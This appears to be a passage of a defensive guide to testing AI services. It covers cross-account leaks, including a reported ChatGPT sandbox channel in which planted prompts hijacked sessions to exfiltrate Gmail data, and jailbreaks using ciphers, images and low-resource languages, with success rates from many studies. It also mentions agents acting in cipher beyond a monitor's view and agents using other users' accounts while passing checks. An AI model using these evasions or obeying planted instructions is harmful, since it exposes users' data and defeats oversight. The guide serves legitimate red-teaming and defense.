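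MemLeak, the study of pooled memory mentioned earlier, tested three ways to enforce permissions: giving each user a separate store, filtering by owner during the search, and checking the owner of whatever the search returned. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that any one of them could block the leak. Because a working control can hide a failure in another, an operator who uses two should test each on a private copy of the system with the other switched off.

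### A shared service behind isolated sandboxes

Customers may also share a service without knowing it exists. ChatGPT can run code in a container, an isolated environment that cannot connect directly to other accounts' containers. The containers in this case also had no ordinary internet access. Their code still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them all reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a product that stores and distributes packages.

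In *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (September 2026), Check Point Research reported that this service let accounts exchange data. Besides downloading packages, containers could use their credentials to attach text to a stored package as metadata, and other accounts' containers could read it. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers confirmed this by writing a test value from one account and reading it from another moments later.

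That was enough to let two cooperating accounts pass messages, but stealing a victim's data required more. As ilsoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* stresses, an attacker could not simply pick an account and read its email. Three things had to be true:

- The victim's session had received the attacker's instruction. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the victim pasted a malicious prompt, opened a shared conversation that contained one, or used a custom GPT with the instruction hidden in its settings.
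- The victim's and attacker's containers could both read and write metadata in the same package service.
- The victim's session had access to something worth stealing. This always included the conversation, and it could include email or files if the victim had connected those apps and given ChatGPT permission to read them.

Check Point demonstrated the whole attack. When the victim sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it normally. It also picked up the attacker's command from the package service, retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the data where the attacker's session could collect it. Medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only sign of the attack was a label beside the reply, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the data.

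OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the copy of Artifactory involved, and the channel between accounts no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. The shutdown did not stop planted instructions from hijacking a session, a problem that OpenAI says is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Check Point warns that other providers' systems may have the same design.

OpenAI's own experimental agents had used an internal Artifactory service as a message board during the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident also involved other vulnerabilities and did not concern customers' ChatGPT accounts. In both cases, a package delivery service became an unplanned message channel, so operators have good reason to check their own package services.

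To test for leaks through shared tools and storage, an operator should list every service that a sandbox can reach and check whether the sandbox can write anything there, including labels, comments and log entries. If it can, the tester writes a canary from tenant A's sandbox and looks for it from tenant B's. The tester should run these commands directly rather than through the model, since the model might refuse them and hide an open channel. Outside testers should ask for permission first, because a bounty that covers the chatbot may not cover the internal services behind it.

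### Replies that reach the wrong session

In March 2023, ChatGPT leaked data between users without an attacker or a planted instruction. Its servers used Redis, a fast data store, and requests from different users shared a pool of open connections to it. If the software cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply could stay in the connection. The next request to use that connection then received the leftover reply, even if that request came from a different user.

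*The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), from the software blog tianpan.co, reports that ChatGPT leaked names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit card numbers between users over nine hours. The fault was in the library that connected ChatGPT to Redis, so a review of ChatGPT's own code could easily have missed it. An ownership check on the original request would not have prevented the leak, because each user had asked only for their own data.

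That bug has been fixed, but any service that reuses connections could have a similar one. A tester who sends one request at a time from two accounts will probably never trigger it. The operator needs to run many accounts at once on a private copy of the service, have each ask only for its own canary, and cancel some of the requests partway through. Every reply should contain the requesting account's canary or an error.

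A test of 100,000 requests with no mix-ups is still compatible, by the 3/n rule, with a true mix-up rate of up to three in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would send about 300 replies a day to the wrong person. The test therefore needs to be very large, and the operator should repeat it after updating any library that manages connections.

### Leaks between people who share an agent

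Colleagues who share an agent can expose each other's information through ordinary use. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run themselves, may put direct messages from different people into one session unless its operator sets up stronger isolation. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks a lab's agent to remember their medical appointment on Friday afternoon. When another student asks who is free on Friday, the agent's answer may reveal the appointment.

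Shared state can also make the agent's answers wrong. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 34 conventions that made sense for one user but would mislead another. For example, one user might tell the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. If the agent stores this, it may later give the wrong count to a colleague who means the previous calendar year.

The researchers paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent could do correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In two settings, it answered questions about hospital records from the MIMIC-III and eICU databases, using a shared memory of earlier questions and solutions. In the third, it worked in a simulated Slack workspace where it could see every user's past messages. The table shows how often the convention changed the second user's result.

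| Setting | Meaning of a term | Data handling, such as rounding | Working procedure | Overall | Overall after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 6% |

These rates show what can happen when a misleading convention affects a task, but they don't measure how often this happens in a normal office. The samples are also small, with at most 27 runs for each type of convention in the Slack setting.

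The last column shows the effect of having a model remove personal conventions before the agent stored anything. This worked well for Slack, where the shared state was all conversation. It worked less well for the hospital databases, because the cleaned memories still contained program code that followed the old convention, which the agent copied. Users would seldom have noticed the failures, since before cleaning, 98% of those on eICU were wrong answers and only 2% were missing answers. A tester should therefore know the correct answer in advance and run the same task with and without the first user's convention in memory.

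Labelling each memory with its owner may not be enough to prevent leaks. In tests described in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the software labelled every preference with its owner and instructed the agent to prioritise the current user's preferences. Agents still sometimes applied other people's preferences, such as a hot drink or a business-class flight. Owner names worked much better for the shared logins that So and colleagues studied. This may be because a login clearly belongs to one person, while a preference can look like useful general advice.

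Letting the model decide who may see private information is also risky. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that labels whether each piece of information is appropriate for the task and which users may see it. Better system design reduced leaks, but even leading models could not reliably restrict information to the users entitled to see it. When a rule is as simple as "only Mira may read this", software should enforce it before the text reaches the model.

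To find where a leak begins, testers can follow a planted fact through the system. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) gives each simulated user nine pieces of identifying information and further personal facts, whose privacy depends on that user's survey answers. The study places the facts in files with dull names in the agent's working folder, including a half-finished loan application. It records whether the agent opens the file, then whether the fact reaches the material the software uses to write memories, the user's own memory store or another user's store. If the fact reaches only the user's own store, the boundary between users has held, although the agent may still have stored something it should not have.

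Testers should also check what happened in the other user's account. In the stress test by So and colleagues, where memory presented another user's login as the current user's, agents passed the benchmark's official check on 29 tasks while using someone else's account. In one case, an agent bought the right earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine of the task's tests. Comparing the other user's account before and after the task would reveal a purchase like that, but not that an agent had read the user's email, because reading leaves the contents unchanged. Testers therefore need the access logs as well.

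## Testing with encoded and disguised text

A customer who cannot reach another tenant's data may still get forbidden help from the model by disguising a request. The basic test is to send the same request in plain English and in disguise, then compare the replies. The results are easy to misread, since a model may give no harmful answer only because it failed to read the request, or may comply but give a wrong answer.

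### Common disguises

The table shows the main families, using the harmless word "invoice" where a short example is possible.

| Family | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encodings | aW52b2ljZQ== (Base64), or Morse code | A published rule converts the text, and ordinary software can reverse it |
| Ciphers | lqyrlfh (each letter moved three places along the alphabet) | A rule or key replaces or rearranges the letters |
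| Look-alike or invisible characters | An "o" from the Cyrillic alphabet | People see the same word, but software receives different characters |
| Split words | "in", "vo" and "ice" in separate places | No single piece contains the word |
| Text as pictures | A photograph of the word | A text-only safeguard receives no words at all |
| Notation or program code | A request rewritten as set theory, or as a program to complete | The meaning survives, but the usual wording disappears |

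Attackers can combine these. Translation works as a disguise too, although testing it requires people who know the language.

### Why a disguise can work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced "mismatched generalization", the explanation that NIST later adopted. A model learns to read from an enormous range of text, including plenty of Base64, but its safety training uses far fewer examples, so it can read many forms of text in which nobody trained it to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still relies on this explanation, and adds that models tend to overfit to the particular patterns in their safety training.

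Wei and colleagues tested Base64 encoding on 32 harmful requests. In plain English, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude v1.3 with none. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, the figures rose to 34% and 38%. When only the request was encoded, they were 9% and 0%, so a test that leaves the replies in plain English can miss most of the failures.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, complied with only 3% of the Base64 requests. But 91% of its replies were garbled or off topic, so it was no better at refusing them. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read the requests. An upgrade can therefore create a weakness that the previous model did not have, even if the developer does not change the safety training.

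The safeguard classifier is often a smaller model than the one it protects, so it may be unable to read a message that the larger model reads easily. Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model itself.

A classifier can also misclassify words that it receives. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests inside program code. When the researchers put requests in pictures, the text-only classifiers blocked none because they had no access to the words. More accurate classification would therefore help with the code but not with the pictures.

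### Decode checks and matched requests

Before testing refusals, the tester should check that the model can decode the disguised text. To do this, the tester asks it to decode harmless messages and compares the results with the originals. If the model recovers only one message in 20, a low attack success rate is almost no evidence of whether it would refuse a harmful request it could read.

The harmless messages should be about as long as the harmful requests, because longer encoded text is usually harder to read. The tester should also repeat the check for every new model, since the old model's result may no longer apply.

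Tests with harmless messages can overestimate how well a model decodes harmful ones. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked several models only to decode text, not to act on it. With a simple letter-shifting cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts but only 64% of harmful instructions. With Morse code, the figures were 95% and 61%. Refusals probably account for most of the gap, although the texts also differed in length and style. GPT-4o decoded 86% of both kinds of text in Morse code.

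The encoding also needs checking. Software can decode a Base64 request and confirm that it matches the original, but there is no exact check when a language model writes the disguise. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the model that translated requests into classical Chinese refused to translate 26 of 100. The test used its refusals in place of the translated requests, so those 26 could only count as failed attacks.

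The main test then needs four sets of requests:

- Harmless questions in plain English show how accurate the model normally is.
- The same questions in encoded form show how much accuracy the disguise costs, and how often the safeguards block harmless encoded text.
- Harmful requests in plain English show the ordinary refusal rate.
- The same harmful requests in encoded form show whether the disguise gets past the safeguards.

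Test results can be misleading without encoded harmless questions. If a service blocks every harmful request in Morse code but also blocks a Morse code question about the capital of France, it is rejecting the format, and the results don't show that it can recognise harm. Blocking the format may be a good policy, but it offers no protection when an attacker switches to a format the service accepts.

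### Grading an encoded reply

The tester should decode each reply before giving it to a judge, because a judge that cannot read it may mistake an encoded refusal for an answer. Models make spelling errors when they write encoded text, so automatic decoding sometimes fails. Wei and colleagues therefore graded the models' replies by hand.

Some replies are unclear, meaning they are neither refusals nor answers. With ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places, 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude v1.3's were unclear. Counting unclear replies as refusals would make both models look safer than the evidence supports. It is better to report them separately, along with the decode rate.

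Models also tend to repeat an encoded request without answering it. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge following standard grading rules could count such an echo as a harmful answer. They added rules against counting echoes or answers to a different question as harmful.

The accuracy of the model's answers needs a separate grade. Few testers can tell whether dangerous technical advice would work, and many should not try to find out. They can instead encode harmless questions from the same field that have known answers. This assumes that the encoding affects harmful and harmless questions in the same way.

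### From decoding to a useful answer

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests in a cipher. The model decodes 120 of them (60%), complies with 36 of those 120 (30%), and gives accurate answers to 18 of those 36 (half). The share of requests that produce an accurate harmful answer is:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.09, or 9%

A report could also give the result of the same test as 30% or 18%. The model complied with 30% of the requests it had read, and this rate matters most to the people who train it to refuse. It agreed to answer 18% of all 200 requests. The 9% figure comes closest to measuring the help an attacker would get. A report should give the results for all three stages, so that readers can see where the attack failed.

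An upgrade could make the model more dangerous without making it more willing to comply. If the next model decodes 95% of the requests, still complies with 30% of those it decodes, and gives accurate answers 90% of the time when it complies, then about 26% of all requests (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) will get an accurate answer. That is almost three times the old model's rate.

The first stage, decoding, is the hardest to measure. An answer on the right subject shows that the model decoded the request, as does a refusal that names the subject. A stock refusal is ambiguous because a model may also refuse text it can't decode. When many responses are stock refusals, the tester has to estimate the decode rate from harmless text encoded the same way, and report that the rate was estimated this way.

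### Whether jailbroken answers get worse

For several years, there was some comfort in the idea that a jailbroken model might give poor answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss directly. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless maths and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get round the refusals, and compared the answers with the correct ones. They define the jailbreak tax as:

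(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. To also test existing safety training, the researchers rewrote maths problems to involve counting bombs or drugs. They wrote equivalent problems about unicorns and potions to separate the effect of the jailbreak from that of an odd subject.

Across eight jailbreaks, none of them a cipher, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The attacks that got past refusals most often did not consistently have the lowest tax. The tax was also no lower for larger models, at least among Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

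*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a much less comforting result. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug bounty participants and professional red-teamers.

The tasks were five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology, covering graduate-level science, knowledge related to biological weapons, virology, laboratory procedures and DNA cloning. The researchers phrased each question in ten ways and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They did the same without a jailbreak to get a fair baseline.

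On average, the jailbreaks lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 33.1% relative to normal (20.4 percentage points). With thinking set to the maximum, Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by only 7.7% (7.1 points).

Even the figure for Opus 4.6 mostly reflects one task. The model's score on DNA cloning fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, while its scores on the other four sets fell by an average of about three percentage points. The cloning questions were long, and a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each. Across all the tests, the jailbreaks that added the most text tended to lower scores the most.

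The ability to decode explains much of the difference between models. In transcripts from three of them, successful decoding and correct answers had a correlation of 0.79. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Base64 and Morse code reduced the stronger models' accuracy only slightly, but a few elaborate ciphers were difficult for all of them.

The 2025 and 2026 findings may both be right. The most damaging attacks in the earlier study used a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly, which can confuse the question or bury it in irrelevant context. A cipher preserves the full text, so a model that decodes it correctly recovers the original question. The studies also scored accuracy differently. Nikolić and colleagues counted only the replies in which the model gave an answer, while Zhu and colleagues counted every question.

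The newer result is the better guide to current models. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and if the trend continues, they will lose even less ability. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. The main doubts about their evidence are that it covers only one company's models and that the questions were harmless.

Long tasks may still be harder to do in encoded text. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing worked as a research agent on biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by 40% on average. Unless the researchers pushed it to keep using the cipher, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, where a monitor could have read everything. Even when pushed, it used the cipher in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending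 on the cipher. An attacker who found a better way to keep an agent working in cipher might see a smaller drop in performance.

### How often encoded attacks get through

A classifier may block an encoded request that the model could answer. Zhu and colleagues also ran their jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology requests on each of three models. The classifier examined both the request and the reply, and most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it. A few complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

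The most successful attack was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which uses an automated search for text that misleads the classifier instead of a cipher. It got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Stopping Base64 and Morse code is therefore a fairly easy test for a service to pass. The sample was also small, so an attack that failed on all 25 requests could still have a true success rate of about 12%.

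Encoded attacks also did poorly in the student exercise that Giarrusso and colleagues reported in October 2025, but perhaps for a different reason. In that exercise, 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. Their nine tasks included getting it to produce biased or dangerous text and to reveal a secret word.

| Technique | Successful conversations | Success rate |
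|---|---|---|
| Building up misleading or harmful context | 34 of 198 | 17.2% |
| Role play and fiction | 105 of 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 36 of 250 | 14.4% |
| Overloading the model with complex tasks | 38 of 289 | 13.1% |
| Giving it conflicting goals | 74 of 624 | 11.9% |
| Claiming special privileges | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 13 of 139 | 9.4% |
| No particular technique | 7 of 110 | 6.4% |

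The difference between using encoding and using no technique is small enough to be due to chance. Minerva-7B may have been unable to read many of the encoded requests, and a decode check would have shown whether it could. Most conversations also mixed several techniques, so the table does not isolate the effect of each.

Some narrower techniques did much better. Attacks that told the model how to begin its answer succeeded 31.1% of the time. "Do Anything Now" prompts, which combine fiction with conflicting goals, worked in 7 of 22 conversations, and trigger phrases that earlier researchers had found by computer worked in 12 of 51. Even a tester with a small budget should try techniques like these as well as ciphers.

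Rivasseau (2026) reported in September, in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, that cipher attacks can work through the ordinary interfaces of frontier models. Results from a small model are therefore not enough to dismiss encoded attacks.

### Decoding a request before screening it

An obvious defence is to decode every request before the classifier sees it. In their July 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested such a system with two small open models that read both text and images. The system works in four steps:

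1. The model transcribes any text in a picture.
2. It restates the request in plain English without answering it.
3. The classifier screens the restatement.
4. If the classifier lets it through, the model answers the original request.

The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests in 11 ways. The table gives the success rates against one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the WildGuard classifier.

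| Disguise | No defence | Classifier | Classifier and decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 47% | 12% | 1% |
| Formal logic | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Classical Chinese | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Base64 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Program code | 59% | 45% | 46% |
| Picture of a numbered list | 16% | 12% | 3% |
| Picture of a flowchart | 28% | 25% | 9% |
| Picture with faint text | 21% | 20% | 7% |
| Picture with partly covered text | 27% | 31% | 8% |
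| Picture of the key phrase | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Picture with distracting questions | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| At least one of the 11 | 89% | 77% | 68% |

The Base64 row looks safest, at 1%, only because Qwen could not decode any of the 100 Base64 requests. A stronger model might do much worse.

Decoding helped against most of the other disguises. It didn't help when the request was hidden in program code, because Qwen's restatements described a harmless programming task and left out the hidden request. In the picture with distracting questions, the harmful request was split into several pieces, and the restatement often failed to put them back together.

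The last row matters most if attackers can choose their disguise. Decoding lowered the average success rate per attack from about 19% to 11%, but 68 of the 100 requests still got through in at least one form because different disguises worked for different requests.

The researchers then had the classifier screen the text from before the restatement as a second check. This made the system safer, but it refused many more harmless requests. Each cell in the next table gives the share of harmful requests that got through in at least one disguise, followed by the share of harmless requests refused.

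| Classifier | Alone | With decoding | With decoding and second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77%, 48% | 68%, 62% | 43%, 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75%, 49% | 68%, 62% | 50%, 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84%, 65% | 71%, 59% | 63%, 85% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 66%, 29% | 78%, 33% | 49%, 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79%, 44% | 81%, 47% | 58%, 62% |

The classifier LlamaGuard-3 blocked 94% of the program-code attacks in their original form, but only 21% after decoding removed the suspicious code. The second check included the original text again, which restored most of the protection. An operator who adds a decoder should therefore keep screening the undecoded request too.

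The very high refusal rates were measured on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen refused 26% of them even without a classifier. Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals, though the study does not show how many. The defence also nearly doubled the response time.

More than 40% of requests got through in all 30 combinations of model, classifier and defence. Adding another defence, which paraphrases each request several times and takes a vote, reduced this to 30% in one set-up, but that system refused 84% of the harmless requests. Both models in the study had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may decode more reliably and do better.

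Anyone who repeats such a test should check what the defence receives. The researchers' software at first gave two rival defences the undisguised request, which a real defence would never receive. They found the mistake in an audit and reran the tests, and the changes in the results were fairly small.

### Training, screening replies and refusing unreadable text

Training the model to refuse encoded requests avoids the need for a separate decoder, because the model can in principle judge any text it can read. But developers cannot include every possible encoding in the training examples. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, yet for each of their 32 requests, some other attack worked. This evidence concerns role play, so it is only suggestive for ciphers. A developer who trains on encoded text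 should keep several encodings out of the training data and use them to test whether the model's refusals generalize.

Screening replies can help because a harmful answer may be in plain language even when the request was not. If the reply is encoded too, the classifier must still detect harm in encoded text. The good results for Anthropic's deployed classifier suggest that screening the request and reply together works well against common ciphers, but they do not show how much screening the replies contributed. Zhang and colleagues screened only requests, so their poor results are not evidence against screening replies as well.

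Giving a classifier a description of known techniques may also help it recognise attacks. When Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 their list of techniques, it recognised 78.0% of 91 successful jailbreaks, up from 65.9% without the list. Every conversation in the test contained an attack, so the test couldn't measure whether the list also causes more false alarms.

Refusing unreadable input is the simplest defence. Some filters measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text, and reject anything with a high score. These filters probably won't reject attacks written as set theory or in classical Chinese, because both are readable. They may also miss some ciphers that add a lot of text. Zhu and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that added the most text tended to have lower perplexity, partly because some repeat the same few predictable symbols.

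Refusing all encoded text also blocks legitimate work. Programmers handle Base64 every day, and a security analyst may need to decode a suspicious email. Maskey and colleagues suggest that the first safeguard should flag a suspicious request for the later ones, which then evaluate the answer.

Whether to reject encoded text depends on the product. An assistant that handles Mira's invoices can reject Morse code and ask her to write normally, with almost no loss of usefulness. A general coding tool can't reject Base64, so its operator has to rely on a classifier that screens the request and reply together and can read what the model reads. The decode check should therefore cover both the classifier and the model. Any encoding that the model can read but the classifier can't should be a high priority for further testing.

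## Testing in languages other than English

Translation can hide a harmful request from safeguards much as a cipher does, but this weakness affects more people. Most customers who write in Yoruba or Telugu are not attackers, and they get less protection than English speakers if safeguards are weaker in their language.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that in 2023 harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Translation alone works much less well against newer models, but their safeguards still vary by language, and many tests misclassify confused replies as safe or harmful.

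### Why refusals can fail in another language

Developers use examples and human ratings, most of them in English, to teach models to refuse harmful requests. According to industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), safety training seldom covers other languages, and when it does, it covers only a few widely used ones. Lemofouet and colleagues add that later training can undo some of the effects of safety training. In one study, training a model on harmless text in a new language weakened its refusals. An operator who adapts a model to a new language should therefore repeat the English safety tests as well.

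In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked for the cause inside three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. For each of 385 harmful requests, they wrote a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording and length. They then translated the pairs into 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by how much training text exists for each.

A model represents a request as long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the space of these activations. If the activations point far enough in that direction, the model refuses. A translated request can therefore fail to trigger a refusal either because the model doesn't represent it as harmful, or because it does but the activations don't point far enough in the refusal direction.

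To tell these apart, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the model's activations, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 50% is guessing. In the top three tiers, the score was at least 85% from the early layers onward, even in languages where the model often complied. The activations apparently encoded the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest tier, the score fell close to 50% in the late layers, so the distinction had largely disappeared from the activations there.

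The researchers also measured the angle between the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in English and the equivalent direction in each other language. At 0° the two directions coincide, and at 90° they have nothing in common. The angles were about 40° to 65° for the high-resource languages and 85° to 90° for the lowest tier. A refusal mechanism trained on English would therefore receive little signal from a harmful request in Yoruba.

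If this account is right, more refusal training might be enough for Turkish or Hindi, but for Yoruba the model must first learn to recognise harmful requests. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not strengthen the signal to see whether refusals returned. Much larger models may also behave differently.

Safeguard classifiers can fail separately from the models they protect. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called UbuntuGuard, in which one model's F1 score fell from 36.94 in English to 1.41 in African languages. F1 combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nobody has established whether weaker safety outside English comes mainly from models, from classifiers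 or from both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because the fix depends on which one failed.

### Choosing languages, scripts and mixtures

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or so languages. The Forum suggests three tiers of coverage: full tests for priority languages, basic tests for additional languages, and a minimum check for low-resource languages. Speaker numbers, regional threats and variety of scripts should influence the choice of languages. Jailbreak tests need to cover more languages than ordinary quality tests, because an attacker can pick a language that almost no customers speak.

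Testers can choose languages with little effort by first asking the model harmless questions in many of them. These questions serve the same purpose as the decode check for ciphers. The best candidates for attack tests are languages that the model understands well but has had little safety training in.

Testers also have to choose which script to use and whether to mix languages. People often type Hindi in Latin letters or mix it with English in one sentence, and a test in formal Hindi script covers neither. Ifebi and colleagues tested four forms of text. The table gives examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate is the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

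| Form | How the researchers made it | Not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | Google Translate | Hindi 15%, Yoruba 100% |
| Mixed languages | They translated only the words that made the request harmful and left the rest in English | Yoruba 82%, Zulu 85% |
| Changed script | They rewrote the translation in another alphabet, usually Latin | Hindi 99%, Chinese 97%, Korean 99% |
| Repeated translation | They translated the request, translated it back into English, then translated it again | Hindi 48% |

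Testing a language in only one form can be misleading. In Hindi, a tester who used only plain translation would report that the model failed to refuse 15% of requests, while one who wrote the Hindi in Latin letters would report 99%.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, tested attacks in 12 South Asian languages and found that they worked best in the native script when models had to state a decision in a fixed format. Attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time in the native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in a mixture of the two.

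Differences in scoring may explain part of the contradiction. Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal as a successful attack. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri counted a reply in the wrong format as an abstention, not a success. A model confused by romanised text could therefore look dangerous in the first study and safe in the second. *Minionese* used romanised Chinese without tone marks, which is ambiguous enough to confuse human readers too.

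One result in *Minionese* also suggests a fault in the conversion to Latin script. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so conversion should have made little difference, yet Qwen's rate fell from 75% to 0%. Testers who convert scripts automatically should have a reader of the language check a sample.

Mixed-language tests need similar care, because swapping individual words by machine, as *Minionese* did, produces sentences that few bilingual people would write. Such text may still be a good attack, but it doesn't show what happens when customers mix languages naturally.

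For an agent, the attack may also come from a document. An invoice that Mira's assistant reads could contain an instruction in Swahili, which a filter trained on English might miss. The tester should plant harmless instructions in several languages and record whether the filter flags them and whether the agent follows them.

### Translating the requests

A bad translation can make a model look safer than it is. If "poison" becomes "medicine" in a harmful prompt, a helpful answer is the right answer, and the test doesn't measure how the model responds to the harmful request. Testers usually check for this by translating the text back into English and comparing it with the original.

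In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) applied this check strictly to Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They used three automatic measures of similarity and kept a prompt only if it scored more than one standard deviation above the average on all three. This left 47 of 314 single requests and 55 of 537 conversations. The filter removed many bad translations, but it may also have favoured short, simple prompts, so the remaining prompts may not be typical.

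Automatic comparison can also miss a translation error that disappears when the request is translated back into English. A better check is to have a second speaker of the language, who has not seen the original, translate the request back. The tester can then judge whether its meaning has changed.

Even acceptable translations can produce different results. After two extra rounds of machine translation, the share of Korean requests that Aya Expanse did not refuse rose from 14% to 51%. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the altered phrasing made it harder for the model to detect harm, but the requests may also have lost some of their harmful meaning. Testers should save the exact translated text and reuse it when they retest.

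Human translators can fix such problems, but studies easily overstate how much they help. Marx and Dunaiski had native speakers correct the opening message of each conversation and then continue it themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The share of conversations that produced harmful content changed as follows:

| Language | Machine-translated script | Native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% (no translation) | 88.1% |
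| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

The researchers conclude that poor translation had limited the attacks' success, which is plausible. But the success rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to improve, so much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies. Individual skill also mattered, since translators' success rates in isiZulu ranged from 29% to 79%. Only one person tested Kiswahili, so the small change there may reflect the tester more than the language.

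Translation can also spread dangerous material. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translators, annotation platforms and machine translation services may all see sensitive requests, so testers should vet these people and services before sharing the requests. Export controls can restrict who may read some technical prompts, which may rule out the best-qualified translator if that person lives abroad.

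### Harms that depend on the place

Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the harms its English-speaking writers thought of. Anyanwu and colleagues therefore wrote 228 of their 400 requests specifically for Nigeria and adapted the other 172 from existing tests. The new requests involved local elections, ethnic stereotypes and materials easy to find there. A linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the requests directly into Nigerian Pidgin.

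Models handled some of these subjects much worse than others. In Pidgin, they gave harmful replies to 44% of requests for stereotypes or discrimination, the highest rate of the four categories, and to 27% of requests for dangerous instructions. They refused 40% of political manipulation requests in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba.

A model's mistakes about local products can be dangerous even without an attacker. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a model that, in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. An English test would not have included those products. In a different kind of example from the Forum, information about biological materials may be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on buying them.

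Testers need translated requests for a fair comparison with English, and locally written requests because these can cover harms that the English set omits. They should keep the two sets of results separate, since a higher failure rate on local requests may come from their subjects rather than their language.

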